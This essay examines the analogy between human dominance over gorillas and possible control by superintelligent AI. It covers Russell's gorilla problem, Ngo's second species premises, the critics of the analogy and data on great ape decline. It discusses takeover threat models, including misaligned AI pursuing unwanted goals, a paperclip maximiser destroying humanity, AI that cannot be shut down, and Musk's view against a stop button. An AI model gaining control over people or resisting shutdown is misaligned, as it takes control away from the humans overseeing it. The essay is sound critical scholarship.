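# Human dominance over other animals as an analogy for superintelligent AI

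## What does the comparison with gorillas claim, and who makes it?

Many writers on artificial intelligence compare the position humans may one day have beside very capable machines with that of gorillas and chimpanzees beside humans today. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but people decide whether its forest stays standing, whether poachers go to prison and whether reserves can pay their rangers. The usual explanation is that humans gained this control by being smarter. These writers argue that if engineers build machines that outthink humans by a similar margin, humans could end up in the gorillas' position.

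Almost nobody disputes the argument's starting point, that humans largely determine what happens to many other species despite being neither the strongest nor the fastest. The argument attributes this to human intelligence, which let people organise large societies and build technology, and then extends the pattern to machines. It depends almost entirely on that explanation and its extension to machines, and a single historical case may not be enough to support them.

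A superintelligence, in this debate, is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. One species dominates another when its decisions largely determine what happens to the other, whether or not it intends harm. A mining company's choice of where to dig, for example, can determine how many gorillas live, even if the company never thinks about them. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers or users did not want it to have, and it need not be hostile to anybody.

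### From Turing to the second species argument

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The best-known version of the argument that uses gorillas comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would likewise depend on what the machines did. This is a conditional claim about dependence, and he does not infer from the gorillas that humans would die out. He immediately adds that humans have the advantage of moving first, since they build the machine and may be able to set starting conditions that let them survive.

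Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, called the comparison the "gorilla problem" in a 2017 TED talk and then in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell remarks that the gorillas' own ancestors produced the species that now rules them. He also uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. In a passage quoted in the blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees either. He writes that this would be little consolation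 to animals "that survive only because we deign to allow it".

"Survival by permission" describes dominance well, and it is a fairly modest prediction. The *Book Review* points out that Russell needs only the premise that technology will keep advancing until machines are smarter than people, and the thought that people should then worry. He does not assume that AI will leap past humans overnight or command swarms of microscopic robots. He treats the gorilla problem as an open question and thinks good design might solve it. Much of the later part of his book describes machines that would treat a human order as evidence about what the person really wants, stay unsure about the answer, and accept being switched off because the attempt to switch them off is also evidence.

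Richard Ngo, who had recently left full-time technical work on AI safety for a PhD, set out the most explicit version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a broad range of tasks instead of one. Ngo begins with the explanation of human power: intelligence allows people to coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and in that way to control the world more than any other species does. AI will eventually do better at the very tasks by which humans keep that control. If it does not want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument, and notes that Russell's gorilla problem is the same idea. Because he finds the short version vague, he breaks it into four premises, and claims that without a concerted effort at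 prevention there is a significant chance that all of them will come true:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, in the sense that they aim at outcomes people would not want and trade off against what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

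In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks his confidence in the four premises, each conditional on those before it. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. He gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 90% for premise 1, 60% for premise 2, 70% for premise 3 and 80% for premise 4. The chance that all four hold is the product, about 30%. The comparison with gorillas bears most directly on whether much greater intelligence brings control. Even if it settled that point and raised premise 4 to 100%, the product would rise only to about 38%. Most of the doubt lies in premises 2 and 3, which are about goals, and the comparison does little to support them.

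The comparison with gorillas also doesn't show that anybody will build a superintelligence, so Premise 1 needs its own evidence from computing. At most, the comparison shows that no law of nature fixed intelligence at the apes' level, because evolution has already produced one large step up from them.

Ngo writes that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to their intelligence, and that they would not have succeeded without that drive. A very capable machine might lack any such drive, so he insists that predictions about AI have to consider motivation. For the same reason, he concedes that his arguments about the goals of AI may rely too heavily on picturing it as a person, though he sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing that to some degree.

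Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He meant this as a plainer rewording of a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who say that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the discussion below *AGI safety from first principles*, one reader objected that Legg's wording makes intelligence useful to its owner by definition, and argued that evidence should decide whether smarter agents do better.

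The objection applies to the gorilla comparison. If "more intelligent" means "better at getting what it wants", then saying that humans dominate gorillas because they are more intelligent only restates that humans dominate them. The claim does explain something if intelligence refers to an ability, such as planning or abstract thought, that can be identified without knowing which species is dominant. Ngo agreed that definitions based on success and definitions based on mental processes might differ in important ways. He thought that a definition based on mental processes would teach more about AI even if both kinds ranked every possible agent the same. His word "cognitive" does at least exclude physical strength, as the comparison with gorillas requires.

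### Power, dependence and a bad outcome

People who use the comparison often conflate three claims: that AI would be powerful, that human fate would depend on it, and that the outcome would be bad. Each claim requires more assumptions than the one before. A system could be very powerful and still leave decisions to people, for example if it only answered questions and had no aims of its own. This is one reason Ngo's second premise matters so much. Gorillas depend on humans because humans act, for instance by clearing land, passing laws and selling timber. A machine that outthought everyone but never acted on its own account would be a strange kind of second species, because the people who asked it questions would hold the power.

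The inference from dependence to a bad outcome is weaker still. Humans pay rangers to protect some gorillas in parks, and have shot others for meat or trophies. Humans are equally dominant in both cases, and the gorillas fare differently because particular people wanted different things. If the comparison holds, what a superintelligence wanted would matter enormously, but the comparison provides very little evidence about what it would want.

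Apes have, on the whole, done badly out of human dominance, but this is mainly evidence about humans. People wanted land, wood and meat, and apes lived where those things were. An AI's goals would come from its training, and premises 2 and 3 are supposed to establish that those goals would put it in competition with people for the same resources. Ngo argues for these premises on grounds that don't depend on facts about animals, namely that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, human desires are complicated, and present tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. By itself, the comparison with gorillas supports at most the claims about power and dependence, and only if someone builds a superintelligent AI.

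Those two claims are still substantial. The conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles* borrows an illustration from Russell, in which humanity receives a message from space saying that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt the message, and might doubt that the aliens were hostile, but they should still expect a landing to be a huge event and put a lot of effort into making it go well. Ngo adds a warning that people who repeat the illustration tend to leave out. He does not want it used to argue that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. If the chance were that low, he thinks the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion, which researchers should clear up first.

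### A tiger, a tribe and a chimpanzee

By 2026 the comparison had spread well beyond specialists, and writers were using other animals too. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) begins with his pet rabbit, which accidentally bit his finger while trying to move a towel. A tiger, he writes, would have killed him. People mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, because they can train them and hold them down if necessary. They have never had to apply this rule to intelligence, because humans have been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded history. Smith expects that to end within a couple of years and thinks it arguably has already. He cites AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, its solutions to open mathematical problems and its top grades in graduate courses, but grants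 that every measure of intelligence is open to dispute and that people still do some things better. He concludes that everyone alive will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger", with humanity's destiny now mostly outside its control.

The rabbit example adds the idea of an accident. The rabbit meant no harm, but Smith argues that the same mistake by a stronger animal would have killed him, so the danger comes from the difference in strength and not from malice. That is a claim about power and dependence. The tiger is an awkward choice, though, because humans dominate tigers just as they dominate gorillas, despite the tigers' strength. The image works only if the reader lets strength represent intelligence, and it suggests a sudden attack, whereas the gorillas' predicament has more to do with land and law.

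Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, emphasizes the third claim. In August 2025 he called on technology companies to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people as a mother protects her baby. He returned to the theme at a conference in New York in May 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Hinton expects AI to become much more intelligent than humans, and puts the chance that it causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Chimpanzees appear in his talk as the ancestors of humans rather than as a species humans dominate. He says competition between warring bands of chimps made humans loyal to their own group and extremely nasty to others, and he fears that the race between companies to build the smartest AI will produce unkind beings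 in a similar way.

Hinton uses apes to explain where a being's character comes from, which the gorilla comparison leaves out. He concludes that while everybody is trying for more intelligence, somebody ought to be working on machines that care about people. He thinks this is still possible and that almost nobody is putting much effort into it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, answered that researchers are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings, and not beings themselves. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency would go if Hinton were wrong that researchers are creating beings. This seems to overstate what Marcus's objection shows. It counts against the idea that machines care or have an inner life, but dominance requires only that a system can outplan people and act on the plan, which it could do without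 an inner life.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has used the comparison with apes more often than either. In an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them all into a very small habitat, which is why so few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. He wanted people to treat the threat from AI with more urgency. By July 2026 he was drawing a different conclusion. According to Népszava's *Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report on his interview with *The Economist*, he was asked who would run the world once AI exceeded the intelligence of all humans together. He answered that it is hard to imagine the chimpanzee in charge. He also said that people should probably not press a button to stop AI development if one existed.

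Musk's gentlest version of the comparison comes from a conversation with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, for the podcast *The Builders*. It was recorded on 6 August 2026 and released on 20 October, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 in *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. Musk imagines a world with a million times more digital than biological intelligence, an illustrative figure. "It's hard to imagine humans being in control in that scenario," he says in a clip that Semana included in *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, adding that he hopes the AI will be nice to people. In the Chinese translation that 钛媒体 published as *马斯克最新访谈*, he says that humans would not necessarily have to take orders from machines, and that a superintelligence probably would not care about people at all. Humans do not manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle but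 let them live in their habitat, he says, and AI might treat humans in much the same way.

This claim describes how the dominant party behaves and does not dispute its dominance. The Vietnamese outlet CafeF, in *Tôi hy vọng AI sẽ đối xử tốt với chúng ta*, correctly reports that people would not be in control just because an AI had no interest in managing them. Musk's two descriptions of the apes are also less opposed than they sound. The people who cleared the forests mostly had no plans for the chimpanzees either. They wanted the land, and the remaining apes live on what was left. Whether indifference is safe depends on whether the indifferent party needs something the weaker one has, which Musk's remark about the jungle does not address.

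He argues that there is reason for hope because a curious, truth-seeking AI would rather watch humanity develop and spread to other planets than live in a universe without it. Human curiosity about chimpanzees gives this argument only mixed support, since it has led people to study them in the forest but also to cage them in laboratories.

Musk's example of dolphins and whales counts against the simplest form of the argument, in which intelligence alone brings dominance. He told Isaacson that these animals are very intelligent but cannot manipulate complex objects, which makes their intelligence much less useful. He added that robots able to shape objects would make machine intelligence far more useful, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk discusses AI, robots, and a million-times-larger economy in new podcast*. Ngo had already named drive as something that humans needed besides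 intelligence, and Musk in effect adds the ability to manipulate objects. If Musk is right, a superintelligence confined to data centres would have less power over people than a human has over a chimpanzee, at least until it had robots, or people willing to act for it.

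## What kind of argument is it, and how much can one case prove?

Ngo's premises cover the whole case for worrying about AI, and the apes bear on only part of it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024 for a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out that part by itself. With each claim on its own line and the conclusion spelled out, the argument runs:

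1. Humans dominate other animals. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. Humans dominate because their cognitive abilities are superior.
3. So if another "species" appears with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control over the future.
4. AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability.
5. So humans will lose control over the future.

The wiki page adds to line 3 that the future would lose most of its value, again moving from dependence to a bad outcome without support. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, AI Impacts, 2024) gives a shorter version that omits this claim and ends with "AI will dominate humans". It also attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", which allows that coordination may matter more than individual intelligence.

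Line 3 is the riskiest because it covers any species that could ever exist, while lines 1 and 2 describe the history of only one. Aristotle called this pattern the argument from example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In his illustration, the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians went badly, so fighting neighbours is bad, and Athens should therefore not fight its neighbour Thebes. The conclusion about Athens follows logically once a listener grants the general rule about neighbours, but inferring that rule from a single war is doubtful.

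Another way to handle such an argument is to treat the general rule as a premise in its own right and look for evidence that supports it. In the gorilla case, that evidence might come from counting cases or from an account of how superior cognition produces control. These are very different arguments, and people who cite gorillas often make neither.

### Four ways to take the comparison

Some people use the analogy only to illustrate how helpless humans might be. In a January 2024 essay that opens his series on "otherness and control", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that when he has two sentences to explain AI risk, he often uses "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Philosophy Pages' *Analogy* notes that not every analogy is an argument, since people often compare things simply to explain them. An illustration has no conclusion to refute, so critics can object only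 that it misleads. Carlsmith himself objects that the story of one species threatening another leaves out curiosity and fellow feeling. He contrasts it with the film-maker Craig Foster, who dived daily in a South African kelp forest until a wild octopus would sit on his chest.

The analogy can also serve as an existence proof. One genuine example is enough to show that intelligence can give one kind of creature power over a physically stronger kind, however many clever animals have failed to dominate anything. To defeat the proof, a critic would have to show that the example isn't genuine, for instance that humans owe their position to accumulated culture and could not have gained it through intelligence alone. But the proof shows only that intelligence *can* bring dominance, not that it probably will. These two claims are easy to confuse. When AI Impacts asked its readers to vote on its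 list of arguments, one reader objected that the poll did not separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely", and reported having answered the second question and often voted no.

Read as an induction, the argument uses a count of past cases to conclude that superintelligent AI will probably dominate humans. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for such estimates, puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, assuming that the trials are alike and nothing else is known about them. Counting human dominance as one success in one trial gives 2/3. But Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees, though much more intelligent than mice, have never controlled their fate, and AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. Adding those two pairs as failures lowers the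 estimate to 2/5. Counting human dominance over 98 species of mammal as 98 separate successes, with no failures, raises it to 99%. These calculations are only illustrations, but they show that the induction is weak because its result depends almost entirely on how one counts the cases. The comparison itself gives no basis for choosing one way of counting over another.

The causal version of the argument is that the mechanism that gave humans control would also work for a machine, so it doesn't depend on the number of cases. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes the human side. People can plan, learn, communicate, deduce, experiment and cooperate in ways other species can't, and when they use these abilities within an inherited culture and technology, they can collectively transform the world. He defines "more intelligent" as better at such things rather than better at "achieving objectives",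 which avoids a possible circularity in definitions like Legg's.

Mice and moths are a weaker objection to this version, because its defender can answer that chimpanzees lack some of the abilities the mechanism needs, such as the ability to pool knowledge across many individuals. The defender must then say which abilities matter and show that an AI would have them. Critics can defeat the causal argument by showing either that something other than cognition produced human dominance or that some feature of the AI's situation would stop the mechanism from operating. Of the four readings, only this one could support a real expectation about machines based on what happened to gorillas, and it also requires the most evidence.

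### How the comparison does on the usual tests

Textbooks tell readers to judge an analogy by its relevant similarities, its relevant differences, and the number and variety of the cases behind it. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse suggested in 1966 that people write the two situations side by side, so that they can see both how the columns match and what causes what within each column. For gorillas and AI, the layout looks roughly like this:

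| Humans and gorillas | Superintelligent AI and humans | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans plan, learn and communicate far better than gorillas | The AI would do these things far better than humans | Yes, by definition |
| Humans want the land where gorillas live | The AI's goals would come from its training | Unknown |
| Humans have hands and numerous bodies | The AI would need robots, or people willing to act for it | Partly |
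| Gorillas' ancestors did nothing to steer human evolution | Humans choose how to build and train the AI | No |
| Humans largely settle what happens to gorillas | The AI would largely settle what happens to humans | This is the inference |

Similarities and differences between two cases count only if they bear on the feature one wants to infer, so tallying them would not settle whether the analogy holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference. The obvious candidate, that each similarity adds support and each difference takes some away, is easily refuted. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups gives no reason to expect line segments of equal length to do so.

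Hesse turned this into two conditions. The inferred feature must be causally linked to the known similarities, and no essential part of the original case may be known to be missing from the new one. The gorilla comparison plausibly meets the first condition, if cognition did cause human dominance. Whether it meets the second depends on which differences in the table are essential, and people disagree about that.

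*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that the sceptic Michael Shermer argued that predictions of AI doom rest on a "false analogy" between human nature and computer nature, because humans have emotions and computers do not. That difference seems irrelevant. The survey replies with the stock example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which might wipe out humanity, without any anger or ambition, because it had calculated that doing so would help it make paperclips. This answers Shermer's version of the objection, but not Ngo's point that humans also needed a drive to use their intelligence, since the example simply gives the machine a goal.

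Number and variety are the comparison's weakest points. In *The Cumulative Force of Analogies* (2017), the philosopher David Botting argues that further analogues seem to strengthen an argument, which matches most people's intuition. Writers on AI mention gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, rabbits and tigers, but humans are the dominant party every time. This is like trying to show that tall people win at chess by listing the many opponents one tall player has beaten. A more varied set of cases would need a different dominant party. AI Impacts offers one in a counterargument, pointing out that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually gained independence. Colonial history supports the idea that greater capability brings control, but counts against the idea that the control must be permanent. It is still a poor match for superintelligent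 AI, because colonisers and colonised had the same kind of brain, and the colonised could learn whatever their rulers knew.

Two textbook guidelines for judging analogies conflict here. One says that an analogy is more plausible the weaker its conclusion, and the other that it is less plausible the less people know about the things compared. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and inferred that they too might have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing later found the argument suggestive because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because so many unknown properties might matter. People disagree about the gorilla comparison in the same way. It looks reasonable as an argument that AI might end up in control, but if the conclusion is that AI will, then ignorance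 about superintelligent machines, which nobody has yet studied, should weigh heavily.

Scientists usually resolve this difficulty by running a test. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory. He guessed that metal points, which attracted that electricity, would also attract lightning, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can safely test the gorilla argument by building a superintelligence and watching who ends up in charge. Researchers can test parts of it on weaker systems, such as whether an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those experiments would provide direct evidence about machines, but they would not make the case of the apes any more informative about AI.

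### Critics of the form

Carlsmith called the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" in 2021 and "very far from airtight" in a 2024 essay. Besides raising the case of chimpanzees and mice, he objects that human control over other species has limits, and that it is debatable whether intelligence best explains that control, even when culture and technology are included. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He says that whether that control will be good enough is a substantially further question.

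Carlsmith kept the worry behind the gorilla problem but stopped relying on the comparison with apes. In the rest of his report, he argues from six premises about a particular kind of AI system, one that outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks such as science and strategy, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it. He multiplied his probabilities for the premises and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022.

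Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects more broadly that most of the classic arguments depend on toy thought experiments and fuzzy, abstract concepts like "general intelligence", "optimisation power" and "goals", according to the institute's summary, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He finds some newer arguments plausible, but fragile and hard to assess because nobody has yet set them out at length. The phrase "cognitive abilities" in the argument from dominance is vague in the same way. As AI Impacts points out, a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone, so the phrase must refer to some particular set of abilities, which the argument leaves unspecified.

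In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Mike Brock (2026) says that the gorilla supplies "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which capacities would put people in that position. He wishes a podcast host would ask, "Which properties of the animal are we attributing to the software?" The comparison puts software in the human's place and us in the animal's, so the better question is which human properties we are attributing to the software. The rest of the essay more or less takes up that question. A proper argument would set out what the machine can accomplish and then explain how that becomes power over people who may oppose it. Brock thinks the popular version slides from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and from there to being able to pursue a future of its own choosing.

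A similar slide occurs in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). One passage describes a system that is at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, has a goal that nearly everyone opposes, and cannot be corrected or shut down. The passage then says it is "highly doubtful that humans will come out on top" against a system "far smarter" than the smartest human, and quotes Russell on gorillas. "At least as smart" has become "far smarter" within a few lines, and the passage gives the gorilla quotation where it should explain how the machine would win.

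Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, wants people to mostly stop relying on analogies and argue from detailed claims about AI instead. He thinks that analogies give people a detailed but false picture even when the speaker doesn't mean them as models, and that speakers choose them for the image they evoke. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra likened training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that could tear off your face as an adult, and Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepts the chimpanzee as a way to show that misalignment is logically possible, but sees no reason to prefer it to the retriever as evidence that misalignment is plausible.

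Barnett's golden retriever objection weakens Russell's gorilla comparison less than it weakens Cotra's example. In Cotra's example the animal represents the AI, so changing the animal changes the forecast of how the AI will behave. In Russell's, the animal represents humanity, and golden retrievers depend on human decisions at least as much as gorillas do. Replacing gorillas with retrievers makes dependence sound less unpleasant, but it doesn't weaken the claim that humanity would depend on the AI's decisions. The objection therefore works best against people who use gorillas to suggest that the outcome would be bad.

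In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Grace and Young tested how much this and other arguments change people's minds. They surveyed about 570 members of the American public, who estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The second species argument came in the middle group, below arguments about human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing the power AI gives them. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy", and there is good reason to agree, because respondents rated the control passage, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

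### When there is no closer precedent

Defenders of the comparison can concede most of this and still ask what the critics would use instead. Barnett expects that people will shape AIs to fill human roles and that these AIs will gradually become part of society, which he calls a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. A commenter on his essay replies that this too is an intuition about systems that don't yet exist, based on a metaphor about straight lines, and that an explicit analogy at least lets the reader see the reasoning. This is a fair criticism of Barnett's picture, though he had said explicitly that the picture was not an argument. It is a weaker answer to his main demand, because a claim about how a system trains or what it can do can be checked in a way that a resemblance to chimpanzees can't.

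Analogy is a respectable form of argument where better evidence is missing. In his review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observes that people typically use analogies in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Archaeologists could not ask the makers of ancient Moche pots in Peru why they marked the necks. But they noticed that present-day Peruvian potters use similar marks to tell their own pots apart in a shared kiln, and inferred that the ancient marks served the same purpose. The archaeologists had the ancient pots and could compare the marks directly, but nobody has a superintelligence to compare with humans.

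The defenders' other reply is about the burden of proof. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* asks, in a caption in one copy, whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, if they had been given the choice. Almost everyone will say no. Defenders can then argue that anyone who proposes to build something more capable than humans should give people reasons to feel safe, and that those who are worried don't first have to prove it would end badly. That seems right as a rule for decisions with very high stakes. But the rule doesn't make a bad outcome more probable, and if a frightening comparison were enough to trigger it, it would block almost any new technology. The comparison needs at least a credible causal story before it can shift the burden. If it has one, developers will have to answer with facts about the machines themselves, such as what goals their training produces,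 what the systems can reach, and whether people can still switch them off.

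## How did gorillas and other large animals come to depend on human decisions?

Nearly all living gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which live in the forests of western Central Africa. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels et al., 2018) pooled surveys from 59 sites in five countries, where field teams had walked through the forest counting the nests that apes build to sleep in. It estimated that about 362,000 western lowland gorillas were alive in 2013, with a 95% confidence interval of 303,000 to 460,000. This was well above earlier estimates because the surveys were better, not because the population had grown. The population fell by 19.4% between 2005 and 2013, or about 2.7% a year. If it has kept falling at that rate, roughly 250,000 remain in 2026.

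The other three gorilla subspecies are far rarer. Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, has lost about 60% of its population in roughly 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). Surveys in 2016 reported 3,800, but later fieldwork found more, mostly outside national parks, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC*. The last full counts found 1,063 mountain gorillas, and preliminary results from a new census show an increase, according to a Ugandan wildlife official cited in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). Cross River gorillas, which live on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon, number only 217 to 309, based on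 the sum of the national figures in State of the Apes' *African Great Ape Populations, by Range Country, 2000 and Most Recent Estimates*.

Chimpanzees are more widespread, but *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that the western subspecies fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800. In Ivory Coast, State of the Apes lists at least 10,500 western chimpanzees in 2000 and about 410 in the most recent surveys. Strindberg and colleagues found no significant change in the number of central chimpanzees, but IUCN Red List's *Pan troglodytes ssp. troglodytes* (2016) warns that their numbers are probably falling and that surveys lack the statistical power to detect the decline.

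The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List, which ranks species by their risk of extinction. "Critically Endangered" is the list's most serious category for animals that still live in the wild.

| Subspecies | Latest estimate | Red List status | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 362,000 (in 2013) | Critically Endangered | Strindberg and colleagues |
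| Grauer's gorilla | Under 7,000 | Critically Endangered | Senckenberg |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Endangered | Xinhua |
| Cross River gorilla | 217–309 | Critically Endangered | State of the Apes |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000–256,000 | Endangered | *Mapping suitable great ape habitat* |
| Central chimpanzee | 129,000 (in 2013) | Endangered | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Western chimpanzee | 52,800 | Critically Endangered | *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution* |
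| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | 6,000–9,000 | Endangered | *Mapping suitable great ape habitat* |

### Why the apes declined

Hunting is the most widespread threat to gorillas, ahead of logging, agriculture and mining, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *The APES Atlas*, which summarises reports from 70 gorilla sites between 2015 and 2025. Killing great apes is illegal wherever they live, so their safety depends heavily on whether anybody enforces the law. Of the factors Strindberg and colleagues tested, the presence of wildlife guards best predicted how many gorillas lived at a site. Gorillas became scarcer closer to roads where there were no guards, but somewhat more common closer to roads where there were guards. About 59% of the gorillas lived in places without guards. Gorillas and chimpanzees were also more common where local people have a taboo against eating them, though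 most people avoided gorilla meat at only 5% of the sites and chimpanzee meat at 10%.

Apes recover slowly from these losses. A chimpanzee generation lasts about 25 years, so a rate of killing that an antelope population could recover from might wipe out a chimpanzee population.

Clearing forest destroys gorillas' habitat. Strindberg and colleagues found few or no gorillas where the canopy was lower than 15 metres, and they describe oil-palm plantations as incompatible with great apes. Logging is less destructive if the company fells only some of the trees and keeps hunters out. Timber concessions cover about half of the two apes' range, and some of the highest gorilla densities are in concessions certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, all of which have guards. Roads are often the greater danger. People could once enter these forests only on foot or by canoe, according to Live Science's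 *Half of Western Lowland Gorillas May Vanish by 2040*, but new roads have made it much easier for hunters to reach remote areas.

Mining particularly threatens Grauer's gorilla. Armed groups control many of the small mines in its range. Hunting and an illegal trade in bushmeat (the meat of wild animals) accompany the mining. Industrial mines are also among the main threats to western chimpanzees.

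Disease fits the idea of human dominance less well than the other causes do. *More gorillas and chimpanzees living in central Africa's forests than thought* (Cannon, 2018) cites a 2006 paper in *Science* that estimated one Ebola outbreak killed 5,000 gorillas. Strindberg and colleagues found significantly fewer apes where Ebola had struck in the previous 20 years. Nobody decided to infect the gorillas, and a virus can kill them whether or not humans are smarter than they are. But a population is probably less able to recover from an epidemic if hunters have already reduced it and roads have divided its forest. Human decisions therefore influence how much harm disease does, without fully determining it.

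### How mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas are the main exception to the decline, and they recovered because people chose to protect them. One of their two populations lives in the Virunga Mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. It fell from 275 in 1971 to 254 a decade later, as people poached gorillas and destroyed their habitat. Governments and conservation groups then expanded law enforcement, education and tourism, and the population reached 380 in 2003 and 604 in 2015–16.

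*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two sets of gorillas within this population, using data from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the area where both sets lived, but one set also received "extreme" conservation. Staff had accustomed these gorillas to human company for tourism or research. By the end of the period, a separate team guarded each group throughout the day, and vets treated life-threatening wounds and illnesses. The gorillas with extreme conservation increased by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7%. At those rates, 100 gorillas would become about 223 after 20 years with the extra care and about 87 without it.

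Nobody assigned the gorillas to the two sets at random, so some other difference between them might have contributed. Robbins and colleagues found no significant evidence that food supply or group size limited breeding, and 1,000 simulations of the population suggested that chance could explain only a small part of the gap. Veterinary treatment could account for up to 40% of the gap if every treated gorilla would otherwise have died. The researchers attribute the rest mainly to better protection against poachers.

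This protection takes a lot of people and money. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, who removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Tourists pay for much of it. Nearly 20,000 people visited the gorillas in Rwanda in 2008, which brought the park service about $8 million. In Uganda, according to Xinhua, communities near the gorillas receive a share of the tourism revenue, which gives them a reason to see the animals as a livelihood instead of a threat.

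The recovery is also evidence that gorillas depend on people. It happened because people decided that living gorillas were worth having, not because the gorillas got better at defending themselves. Part of their value was that visitors would pay to see them. According to the Senckenberg assessment, the gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting them. The gorillas also can't easily spread into new territory, because up to 820 people per square kilometre live around the Virungas. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* describes the room for both populations to expand as extremely limited.

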